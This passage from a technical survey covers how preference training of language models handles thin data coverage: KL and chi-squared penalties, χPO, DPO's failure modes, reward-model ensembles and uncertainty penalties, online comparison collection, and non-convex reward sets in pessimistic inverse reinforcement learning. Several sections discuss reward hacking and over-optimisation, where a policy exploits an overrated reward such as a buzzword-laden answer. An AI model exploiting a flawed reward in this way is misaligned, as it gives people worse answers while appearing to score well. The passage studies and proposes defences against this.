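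The theoretical guarantee has one error term that shrinks with more stored data and another that shrinks with more comparisons. It applies to an idealised version of the algorithm that picks two policies and samples new trajectories from them, whereas the practical version can only choose from stored trajectories.

Another test suggests caution in judging the learned rewards by these scores. Yang and colleagues trained policies on zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. On the "push" task, zero reward scored 57.5, close to OPRIDE's 59.1, while the best of the other methods scored 30.7. On "soccer", the reversed reward scored 44.0 and OPRIDE 45.4. An offline algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions can do well on such tasks whatever the reward. But on "sweep" and "coffee-push", OPRIDE scored 78.5 and 59.4, while the zero, random and reversed rewards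 all scored 29 or less.

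## Thin coverage in training language models on preferences

A prompt has far more possible responses than any dataset could hold. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, nearly every visit count is zero, so a penalty based on counts would treat almost all responses alike. Researchers instead base the penalty on probabilities from a reference model or on disagreement among several reward models.

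The reference model is normally the language model before preference training, and it often generated the responses that people compared. If it generates response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, then $y$ will appear an average of $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ times in $n$ responses to that prompt. This expected count can be computed even for a response that never appeared. The density ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ compares how likely the trained policy is to generate a response with that response's expected share of the data, as the concentrability coefficient does.

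### KL and chi-squared penalties

The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\hat r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A chi-squared penalty charges for the ratio itself:

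$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Averaging the ratio over the policy's responses is the same as averaging its square over the reference model's.

Suppose a policy gives some response to a prompt half the time, and $\beta = 0.05$. If the reference model gives it one time in a hundred, the ratio of the two probabilities is 50, so the KL penalty is 0.20 and the chi-squared penalty is 2.5. If the reference model gives it one time in a million, the ratio is 500,000. The KL penalty rises only to 0.66, while the chi-squared penalty rises to 25,000. Among 100,000 responses sampled from the reference model, the expected number of examples of this response falls from 1,000 to 0.1.

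The difference matters most after optimisation. The table shows the probability that the best policy under each penalty gives to a particular response in two separate problems. In the first, the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 1 and scores all other responses zero. In the second, a response that the reference model writes 10% of the time really is better than the rest by 0.2.

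| Penalty | $\beta$ | Overrated rare response | Better common response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 | 99.8% | 86% |
| KL | 0.108 | 1% | 41% |
| Chi-squared | 0.05 | 0.001% | 28% |
| Chi-squared | 0.005 | 0.01% | 100% |

A stronger KL penalty suppresses the rare response but also prevents the policy from making full use of a well-supported improvement. The chi-squared penalty can be weak enough to allow the improvement while keeping the rare response rare. In general, if rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. With a chi-squared penalty, the limit is roughly $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limits are about 485 million and 21.

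Some recent large-scale training omits the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two examples from 2025, both in training models to reason. One used rewards computed by fixed rules, which don't depend on how well a set of comparisons covers the responses. According to the same paper, a KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed learned reward but doesn't correct the reward.

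### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why the ratio is the right quantity to penalise. Let $e$ be the reward model's error on a response, measured relative to other responses to the same prompt, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average of $e^2$ over the reference model's responses. Write $C(\pi)$ for the policy's average density ratio, which is the time-weighted coefficient that Jiang and Xie discuss. Then

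$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|\right] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)} \le \beta\,C(\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because $2ab \le a^2+b^2$ for any real $a$ and $b$. Subtracting $\beta\,C(\pi)$ therefore covers the policy's reward error, apart from a remainder that is the same for every policy. The KL divergence gives no comparable bound, because it can stay small while $C(\pi)$ becomes very large.

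Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), applies this penalty without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and fits it to the comparisons. χPO replaces the logarithm with $\phi(z) = z + \log z$ and maximises

$$\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)}\log\sigma\left(\text{clip}\left[\beta\,\phi\left(\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}\right)-\beta\,\phi\left(\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

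where "clip" limits the difference to between $-2R$ and $2R$. The logarithm stays in the formula for a technical reason. The best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards can't then be recovered from the policy. Even a small multiple of the logarithm prevents this, and the guarantee is the same for any weight between 0 and 1, excluding 0 itself.

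With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy falls short of any other policy $\pi$ by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,L}{n}} \;+\; \beta\,C(\pi) \;+\; \frac{V^2e^{4R}L}{\beta\,n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

for $n$ comparisons and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, where $V$ limits the differences between implied rewards. The candidates must include the best policy under the combined penalty. The second term is the cost of too much caution and the third is the cost of too little. Only the coverage of $\pi$ matters, as with the visit-count penalty. The ideal $\beta$ depends on $C(\pi)$, which is unknown. A choice that ignores it still gives a guarantee, but with $C(\pi)$ in place of its square root. The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model, like $\kappa$ in the bound of Zhan and colleagues, and is 22,000 at $R=5$.

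Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between χPO and DPO with one prompt and four responses. The reference model produces $a_0$, which has a reward of 0.5, half the time. It produces $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and otherwise produces $a_3$, which has a reward of 0. One of $a_1$ and $a_2$ has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0. In about 14% of datasets with $n$ comparisons, neither appears, so the learner can't tell which is better and may guess wrong. If it does, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, DPO produces the wrongly favored response 96% of the time, while χPO produces it about 0.5% of the time and $a_0$ more than 99% of the time.

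DPO would work here with a careful choice of $\beta$. At $\beta \approx 0.145$, its loss relative to $a_0$ is only about 0.03. But Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that DPO can fail at every $\beta$. Adding ordinary supervised training on the reference model's responses, a popular remedy, also fails on that construction.

In their experiment, a model with a billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table shows win rates after different amounts of training.

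| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and the difference between the two methods there isn't statistically significant. χPO is more robust when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak, but its win rate still dropped by eight points after four passes at the larger $\beta$.

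The theory also assumes that people's preferences are consistent. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function describes their preferences, and the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a policy is not enough. In their example, the policy's worst-case density ratio is at most 2, yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected shortfall can be at least 1/8. The learner also needs data on the responses that might beat its own.

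### What direct preference optimisation requires of the data

DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, but DPO computes it only on stored responses. Song and colleagues use a counterexample to show that this can leave the KL divergence from the reference model uncontrolled. The reference model generates only $y_1$ and $y_2$, but a third response, $y_3$, is possible. They assume that DPO has learned the rewards of the first two almost perfectly, with each implied reward slightly too low. If this error is 0.01 and $\beta = 0.05$, the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are each $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82, times what they should be. The remaining 18% has to go to $y_3$. Since the reference model never generates $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

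Real language models give every response some positive probability, so the infinity is an idealisation. If the reference model wrote $y_3$ once in a million attempts, that 18% would add only about 0.1 to the penalty, and the harm would depend on how bad $y_3$ was. But nothing in the DPO objective would have lowered the probability of $y_3$. Song and colleagues prove a guarantee for DPO under all-policy coverage, but it bounds the loss in proportion to the all-policy coefficient, which would be a million here.

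Methods that sample from the current model during training need less. In Song and colleagues' analysis nobody labels these samples. A reward model fitted to the stored comparisons scores them, and the learner computes the KL penalty on what the current policy actually writes. Their guarantee for such methods assumes that learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference model itself has a KL divergence of zero, so the trained policy must do at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective, which gives

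$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\hat r] \le 2R'$$

The data therefore need to cover only policies within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference model. Without the bound on rewards, the counterexample would apply here too, because a reward model could give $y_3$ an arbitrarily high score. The assumption is realistic for these methods because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, but DPO has no separate reward to clip.

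This partial coverage condition is still demanding. A policy with a KL divergence of 7 that writes one response half the time can have a density ratio of about a million for that response. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the theorem allows a divergence of 40. χPO has a guarantee based on the coverage of a single policy, but Song and colleagues conjecture that training with a KL penalty can't achieve a useful guarantee of this kind.

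They also tested a compromise called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It fits stored comparisons as DPO does, but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current model. The results below are from the Reddit summarisation task, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| 1.4 billion | KL from reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
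| 2.8 billion | Win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| 2.8 billion | KL from reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO had a lower win rate than full reinforcement learning with a reward model, which requires more computation. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned the last four layers of a chat model with eight billion parameters. HyPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat answers, from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, HyPO left the model's score almost unchanged, at 8.09 compared with 8.10 originally, while DPO lowered it to 7.75.

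When coverage is thin, DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its data, which shifts probability to responses nobody compared. Huang and colleagues treat this shift as a failure of caution. In their four-response example, the probability of $a_0$ falls from 50% to 4%. Song and colleagues show that the shift can also be correct. Suppose three responses lie on a line in feature space, rewards increase along the line, and the data include only the first two. A linear model can learn the direction from those two and move probability to the third, which has the highest reward. Falling probabilities alone therefore don't show whether the model is extrapolating correctly or exploiting an error.

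### Disagreement among reward models

A density ratio does not measure how well the reward model generalises to a particular response. An unusual wording of a familiar answer may be easy to judge, and a common type of response may be hard to judge if it was never compared with an informative alternative. An ensemble of reward models measures uncertainty more directly, as ensembles of environment models do for robots.

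Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five reward models and penalised their standard deviation $u$ alongside the KL term:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta_1\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta_2\,u(x,y)$$

The KL term for an individual response can be negative, although its average over all responses is never negative. If the policy produces a poor response once in a million attempts and the reference model produces it once in a hundred thousand, the logarithm is −2.3, so sampling that response adds a small bonus to the reward. The KL term therefore gives no protection when the reward model happens to overrate such a sample, but a penalty for disagreement can.

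To save memory, the five reward models shared one language model and differed only in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. The five models were too similar after ordinary training. Their disagreement rose quickly early in policy training, which made it hard to tell good responses from those of an over-optimised policy. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that makes the adapters differ more, and disagreement then rose more gradually as the policy moved away from the reference model.

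In their summarisation test, a larger reward model supplied the reference scores. When they trained a policy on the ensemble's average score alone, the reference score eventually fell while the ensemble's score kept rising. Adding the penalty removed this decline. On a dialogue dataset, the diverse ensemble predicted human choices with 72.0% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for a single fully trained model. Calibration error, which is zero for perfect probabilities, fell only from 0.515 to 0.485. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the method can penalise good responses close to the data too heavily.

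*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate this uncertainty, including ensembles and Bayesian approximations. The size and starting point of the underlying language model made the most difference. Most earlier studies had started from general pre-trained models and would have done better with models already tuned for judging responses. A problem specific to preference data is that comparisons can't determine the overall level of a model's scores, so the standard deviation across an ensemble can be large even when its models differ only in that level. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the ensemble loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

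Researchers have combined ensemble scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of these from one formula:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The average runs over the plausible rewards for the response. For very large $\beta$ the formula gives the mean, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it gives the minimum. Keeping only the first correction to the mean gives the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. Suppose four reward models score a response 4 and a fifth scores it 0. The mean is 3.2, and the formula gives 1.5 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.05$ it gives 0.08, so the single low score almost entirely determines the result. The variance approximation fails at $\beta = 0.05$, where it gives −22.4, far below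 any of the five scores.

The same kind of penalty can apply when a model generates several responses and returns the best one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each response's score before choosing among $N$ candidates. Choosing among $N$ samples already limits the density ratio, since it can make a response at most $N$ times as likely as before. With a thousand candidates, a badly overrated response can still be chosen despite this limit, and the uncertainty penalty is meant to prevent that.

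Reward models, like ensembles of environment models, can agree and still be wrong, for example if all of them have learned to favour long answers. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to address this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* by building the reward from a small number of non-negative factors, which discourages reliance on incidental features such as length or style. They report less over-optimisation and better performance on unfamiliar data.

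*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the penalty to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. In one example with four responses to a request for a brief tip, the reward model scored a concise, useful answer 8 and a long one full of buzzwords 20. The average was 9, so the useful answer received an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66, and training would have made the bad answer more likely.

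Their reward model outputs a range for each score, which they calibrate on held-out data. They then multiply each advantage by

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where the noise variance comes from the width of the range and the signal variance is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise. The signal variance also replaces the total variance in the standardisation. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the long answer and 1 for the other three. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.2. However, the formula still subtracts the unweighted average of 9, so the useful answer keeps a negative advantage, which grows from −0.15 to about −0.33. The method weakens the push towards the bad answer without correcting the push away from the good one.

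Pan and colleagues tested how well the uncertainty estimates identify reliable scores. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest ranges, their model explained 54%, 79% and 98% of the variance in scores on three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternatives. They report less reward hacking in the abstract, but in their experiments they trained no policy and measured only how well the model predicted stored scores. The calibration also assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones, which stops being true as the policy produces responses that the data covers thinly.

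Evidence from actual optimisation is stronger in simpler settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking in small grid worlds, where unfamiliar situations are much easier to recognise than in open-ended text.

### Collecting new comparisons

A penalty makes the best of a fixed dataset, but it can't reveal whether an unfamiliar response is good. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a limit on what any method can learn from comparisons of a base model's responses. They study policies that adjust the base model's log-probabilities by a linear function of known features. In their hard cases, the base model almost always writes the same response, while the target policy uses $d$ responses about equally. With $n$ comparisons, the expected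 total error in the policy's $d$ parameters can't be smaller than a constant times

$$d\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a coverage coefficient of about $e^R$ and $R$ is the largest distance allowed between the base model's parameters and the target's. A poorly matched base model multiplies the number of comparisons needed by $C$ at every level of error.

Online RLHF improves coverage by collecting comparisons in rounds. Even a rough first estimate moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch, generated by the new policy, contains more of the responses that matter. Kim, Yun and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. As a simplified example that ignores constants and the factor $d$, suppose each round uses 1,000 comparisons and ends with an error of $\sqrt{C/1000}$, where $C = e^r$ and $r$ is the policy's distance from the target at the start of the round.

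| Round | Distance at start | Coverage coefficient | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,097 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 2.9 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 1.05 | 0.032 |

Collecting all 3,000 comparisons on the base model's responses would leave an error of 0.6, and reaching 0.032 that way would take about a million. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of DPO need on the order of $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons for an error of $\varepsilon$, while any offline method needs at least $C/\varepsilon^2$. This logarithmic rate can't hold for arbitrarily small errors because human choices are noisy. In the calculation, a batch of 1,000 comparisons leaves an error of about 0.03 even when coverage is perfect.

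They also give a version that needs only two rounds. Before training starts, this version selects which pairs to compare so that the answers give information about every direction in feature space. Its guarantee no longer depends on the base model's coverage, but does require features that describe the responses well. In their experiments on language models, repeated rounds of DPO improved steadily and beat training on fixed data, while some existing methods got worse with more rounds.

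Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, explain why a good policy tends to collect good data. With a KL penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over many responses instead of always choosing one. They prove that any candidate policy $\pi$ covers the best policy with an average density ratio of at most

$$1 + \kappa\,\frac{\text{value gap}}{\beta}$$

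where the value gap is how far $\pi$ falls short on the penalised objective, and $\kappa$ grows roughly like $e^{2R/\beta}$. If $R = \beta = 1$, then $\kappa$ is 9.3, and a policy with a gap of 0.1 has a coefficient below 2. Without the KL penalty this relation fails, because a policy that always writes the second-best response may lose almost nothing yet never produce the best one. The bound is also useless for a weak penalty. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, $\kappa$ is about $10^{17}$.

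Sampling from the current model therefore works best when the model can already produce good responses. An alternative is to reward the model for trying responses that the data do not cover. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that a common form of this bonus fails under a KL penalty. The bonus raises the reward model's scores according to the best value a penalised policy could achieve, but the resulting policy samples uncovered responses no more often than it would without the bonus.

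Collecting new comparisons from people in every round is slow and expensive, so many systems use another AI model as the judge. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that repeated training on one such judge's answers can lead to overfitting, and coverage of the responses does not correct a judge's bias. A single extra round may also not be enough, because a policy can find new exploits after developers fix the reward model against the known ones.

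## When the penalty makes the problem non-convex

Inverse reinforcement learning produces a set of candidate rewards, from which the user must choose one. This is easiest when the set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Kim and colleagues argue that Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), the offline method of Zhao and colleagues, loses this property because its penalty on rarely visited state-action pairs is nonlinear and non-convex. In their view, this makes the set less flexible for selecting a particular reward, adding other information or using function approximation.

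The true feasible reward set is convex. An expert is optimal when its total reward is at least that of every other policy, and each of those comparisons is a linear inequality in the rewards. If two reward functions satisfy a linear inequality, so does their average. For the delivery cart, the main road is optimal when the rewards for the main road and the shortcut are 0.6 and 0.4, and also when they are 0.6 and −1. It is also optimal under the average of the two, 0.6 and −0.3.

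### Where the curvature comes from

Before the penalty is applied, RLP's reward for a state-action pair is the state's value $V$ minus the average value of the next state. If the expert doesn't appear to use the action, RLP also subtracts the advantage $A$. The reward is linear in $V$ and $A$, and the permitted choices of these functions form a convex set, so the unpenalised rewards do too.

The penalty depends on $V$ through the standard deviation of the next state's value, multiplied by a coefficient proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Averaging two value functions can cancel differences in value between next states. The standard deviation then falls, so the penalty for the averaged function is smaller than the average of the two original penalties.

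Kim and colleagues give no example, but a two-step task can provide one. In the first state, $s$, the expert uses two actions, $a$ and $b$, with equal visit counts. Action $a$ leads to state $x$ or state $y$ with probability 1/2 each, and $b$ always leads to $x$. In either state, the expert takes one more action and the task ends. Let the coefficient on the standard deviation be 0.5, which is its value after 20 visits if $C = 1$ and $L = 5$ in RLP's formula. The example omits the rest of the penalty because it depends only on counts and the total stays below the cap.

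No value remains after the second step, so the rewards at $x$ and $y$ equal their values, $V_x$ and $V_y$. The standard deviation after $a$ is $|V_x - V_y|/2$, and after $b$ it is zero. The rewards in the first state are therefore

$$r(a) = V_s - \frac{V_x+V_y}{2} - 0.25\,|V_x-V_y|, \qquad r(b) = V_s - V_x$$

and their difference must satisfy

$$r(a)-r(b) = \frac{V_x-V_y}{2} - 0.25\,|V_x-V_y|$$

The table shows two rewards that RLP can produce, both with $V_s = 0$, and the point halfway between them.

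| | Reward at $x$ | Reward at $y$ | $r(a)$ | $r(b)$ | $r(a)-r(b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Second reward | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Midpoint | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The midpoint is not in the set. Rewards of zero at $x$ and $y$ require both values to be zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula gives a difference of 0.

The standard deviation is a convex function of $V$, so only the cap makes the penalty non-convex. The set of rewards is non-convex even without the cap, because each reward must exactly equal a nonlinear function of $V$.

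The rarest pairs contribute little to the curvature that makes the problem non-convex. A pair with one visit has only one recorded destination, so its estimated standard deviation is zero whatever $V$ is. The cap also makes the penalty constant for pairs with few visits. With ten steps, $C = 1$ and $L = 5$, and ignoring the small tolerance terms, the count-based part alone reaches the cap of 10 at five visits or fewer, while the cap never applies at 12 visits or more. The curvature comes from pairs with at least two different recorded outcomes and more than a few visits, and it shrinks as the data grow. At 2,000 visits, the coefficient in the example falls to 0.05, and the midpoint lies outside the set by 0.05 instead of 0.5.

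Whether the set contains the midpoint also depends on which actions the expert takes. If the expert never takes $a$, the reward of $a$ can be lower by any permitted amount $A$, and the set contains the midpoint, with $A = 0.5$. If the expert takes $a$ but not $b$, the difference $r(a)-r(b)$ can rise above the value in the formula but can't fall below it, so the set still excludes the midpoint.

### Which penalties keep the set convex

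A penalty that depends only on the visit count subtracts the same amount from a given pair's reward whatever $V$ and $A$ are, so it shifts the whole set without changing its shape. In the example, $a$ and $b$ have equal counts, so the penalty cancels in the difference between their rewards. The two rewards then give differences of 1 and −1, and their midpoint gives 0, which matches the formula.

The same reasoning applies to any penalty fixed before the rewards are considered, however complicated it is to calculate. In the offline maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues, the penalty comes from neural networks but does not depend on the reward, so subtracting it from every reward in a convex set leaves a convex set.

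| Penalty on a pair | Resulting set of rewards |
|---|---|
| Fixed by the visit count | Convex |
| Fixed by a learned model's uncertainty | Convex |
| Standard deviation of $V$, subtracted exactly | Generally not convex |
| Standard deviation of $V$, subtracted as a minimum | Convex if there is no cap |

In the last row, each reward may be at or below the penalised value instead of equal to it. This restores the missing midpoints, because the region below a curve that bends downwards is convex. Rewards then need a lower limit to stop them from falling arbitrarily far, and a count-only penalty can supply one.

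Switching RLP to a count-only penalty has a statistical price, but only in some cases. Such a penalty has to allow for the largest possible standard deviation, which is about $H$ for a task with $H$ steps. Suppose the log has $K$ trajectories, and let $d_h^\pi$ and $d_h^D$ be the shares of visits at step $h$ under the evaluation policy and in the data. Leaving out constants, and writing $\log\mathcal N$ for the size of the class of value functions, the penalties along the policy's path add up to

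$$\sum_{h,s,a} d_h^\pi\, H\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{K\,d_h^D}} \;\le\; H\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{K}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a} d_h^\pi}\,\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi}{d_h^D}} \;\le\; H^2\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^\star\log\mathcal N}{K}}$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the definition of the average concentrability coefficient $C^\star$ and the fact that the shares add up to 1 at each of the $H$ steps. Keeping the total below $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $H^4SC^\star\log\mathcal N/\epsilon^2$ trajectories. This is the same main term as in RLP's general guarantee, so the variance term does not improve that bound.

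The variance term does help when the evaluation policy is the expert's own and the true rewards lie between −1 and 1. The variances of the next state's value along the expert's path then add up to the variance of the expert's total reward, which is at most $H^2$ for a task with $H$ steps. Assuming the largest possible variance at every step would give $H^3$. Zhao and colleagues use this to reduce the bound on the data requirement from $H^4$ to $H^3$. For a task with 100 steps, dropping the variance term could raise the data requirement a hundredfold, although these are upper bounds and the actual difference may be smaller.

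### What non-convexity costs

Kim and colleagues choose a reward by maximising the gap between the expert's total reward and that of a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random. The gap is linear in the reward, so if the set of allowed rewards is convex and no small change to the reward widens the gap, no large change does either. A solver can therefore confirm that it has found the best reward.

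That test fails in the two-step example. Suppose the expert takes $b$ 90% of the time and the poor policy takes each action half the time. Before the penalty, $a$ and $b$ are equally good, since the expert uses both. After it, $a$ is worse by $0.25\,|V_x-V_y|$, so the gap is

$$(0.9-0.5)\times 0.25\,|V_x-V_y| = 0.1\,|V_x-V_y|$$

This is zero when the two values are equal. It reaches its maximum of 0.2 at (1, −1) and at (−1, 1), which rank $x$ and $y$ in opposite orders. If another part of the task adds $0.02\,(V_x-V_y)$ to the gap, the two peaks become 0.24 and 0.16. A search that starts with $V_y$ above $V_x$ climbs to 0.16 and stops, and nothing near that point indicates that a better reward exists. With 30 choices of this kind there can be $2^{30}$ stopping points, about a billion, and if the choices interact, a solver can't settle them one at a time.

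The 0.2 in the example comes entirely from the penalty, because any reward that makes the expert optimal gives $a$ and $b$ the same total value. Even with a perfect solver, maximising the gap over penalised rewards can therefore favour value functions that make the penalty large, rather than ones that describe what the expert wants.

Adding information about the reward can also make the problem non-convex. A judgement that one trajectory is better than another is a linear constraint on the reward, as is the declared limit on a demonstrator's loss in the work of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues. A convex set of rewards stays convex under such constraints. For RLP's rewards, however, the search is over $V$ and $A$, and the constraints then contain standard deviation terms that can be convex or concave.

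Suppose now that the expert takes only $a$, and that a second demonstrator, who always takes $b$, loses at most 0.1. The penalty on $a$ reduces the apparent loss from $b$, so the constraint becomes

$$A - 0.25\,|V_x-V_y| \le 0.1$$

With $A = 0.6$, the values (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both satisfy the constraint exactly, but the loss at their midpoint, (0, 0), is 0.6. If a solver keeps $A$ at 0.6, the two points are isolated, and no point between them is permitted.

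### How far the objection goes

Users can still compute an RLP reward. Once the user supplies $V$ and $A$, the method calculates an average, a standard deviation and a penalty for each state-action pair at each step. With 20 steps, 100 states and four actions, the averages take about 800,000 multiplications. A user with a shortlist of a thousand candidates can compute the reward for each and compare the results directly. Each result is an ordinary table of rewards, so finding the best policy for it is no harder than for any other table.

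Some searches over the whole set are also tractable. Leaving aside the cap, each penalised reward is a linear function of $V$ and $A$ minus a convex one, so it is concave (its graph bends downwards). A sum of concave functions with non-negative weights is also concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. Maximising the expert's own estimated total reward is a problem of this kind, but it isn't useful, because a reward that is high for every action does as well as any other. The gap between the expert and a poor policy is more informative, but it puts negative weights on the pairs that the poor policy visits more often than the expert does.

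A negative weight doesn't affect convexity where the penalty is constant. In pure expert data, the penalty is constant for every action the expert never takes, since those pairs have no visits. In the cart example, each road has a single destination, so the standard deviation is always zero and the set is convex. Negative weights still cause difficulty for recorded pairs with variable outcomes that the poor policy visits more often than the expert does.

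RLP's statistical guarantee also holds for averages of penalised rewards. With high probability, every penalised reward is at or below the true reward for the same $V$ and $A$, and close to it along the evaluation policy's path. The true reward is linear in $V$ and $A$, so the average of two true rewards is the true reward for the averaged functions. The average of the two penalised rewards is therefore at or below that true reward. The distance between them along the path is at most the average of the two original distances, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. The missing midpoint in the table is thus as safe to use as the rewards on either side of it.

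Filling in all such gaps would give a convex set with the same guarantee, including the improved bound for the expert's own policy. This would suit methods that average over many rewards, such as choosing the centroid of a feasible set, as Lazzati and Metelli propose. It would not make the hard searches easier, because filling the gaps does not change the maximum of a linear objective.

The objection is right about the shape of the set, but how much this matters in practice depends on how someone intends to use the rewards. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, because their experiments compare convex methods with two likelihood methods, not with RLP.

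### Difficulties that have other causes

Removing the penalty wouldn't make every reward-learning problem convex. The likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues nests one optimisation inside another. For neural-network rewards, they prove only that their algorithm approaches a stationary point (where the slope is zero), which may be a local peak.

For rewards linear in the parameters $\theta$, they prove that every stationary point of the surrogate objective their algorithm maximises is a global optimum, but they still describe the problem as not concave. In fact the surrogate is concave in this case. Apart from a constant, it equals

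$$\text{(expert's total reward)} - \max_\pi\,\text{(total reward of } \pi \text{ minus penalties, plus a bonus for randomness)}$$

with the maximum calculated inside the learned model. Each policy's total is a straight line in $\theta$, or a flat plane if there are several parameters. The highest of many straight lines is a convex function, and subtracting it from a linear one leaves a concave function. The penalty moves each line up or down without bending it. The exact likelihood contains a further term that reflects errors in the learned model, and this term can break concavity.

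Unknown transitions can also make the problem non-convex. The super-feasible set of Lazzati and colleagues is a union of convex sets, one for each environment consistent with the data, and a union need not be convex. Suppose the log contains no ferry crossings and the learner knows only that the ferry goes to one of two islands, with values $v_1$ and $v_2$. The main road is worth 6 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the expert can be optimal if either island is worth at most 6.7. The values (20, 0) and (0, 20) meet this condition, but their midpoint, (10, 10), does not, because the ferry is then worth 9 wherever it goes. The sub-feasible set is the intersection of the same sets, so it is convex. In this example, it requires both islands to be worth at most 6.7.

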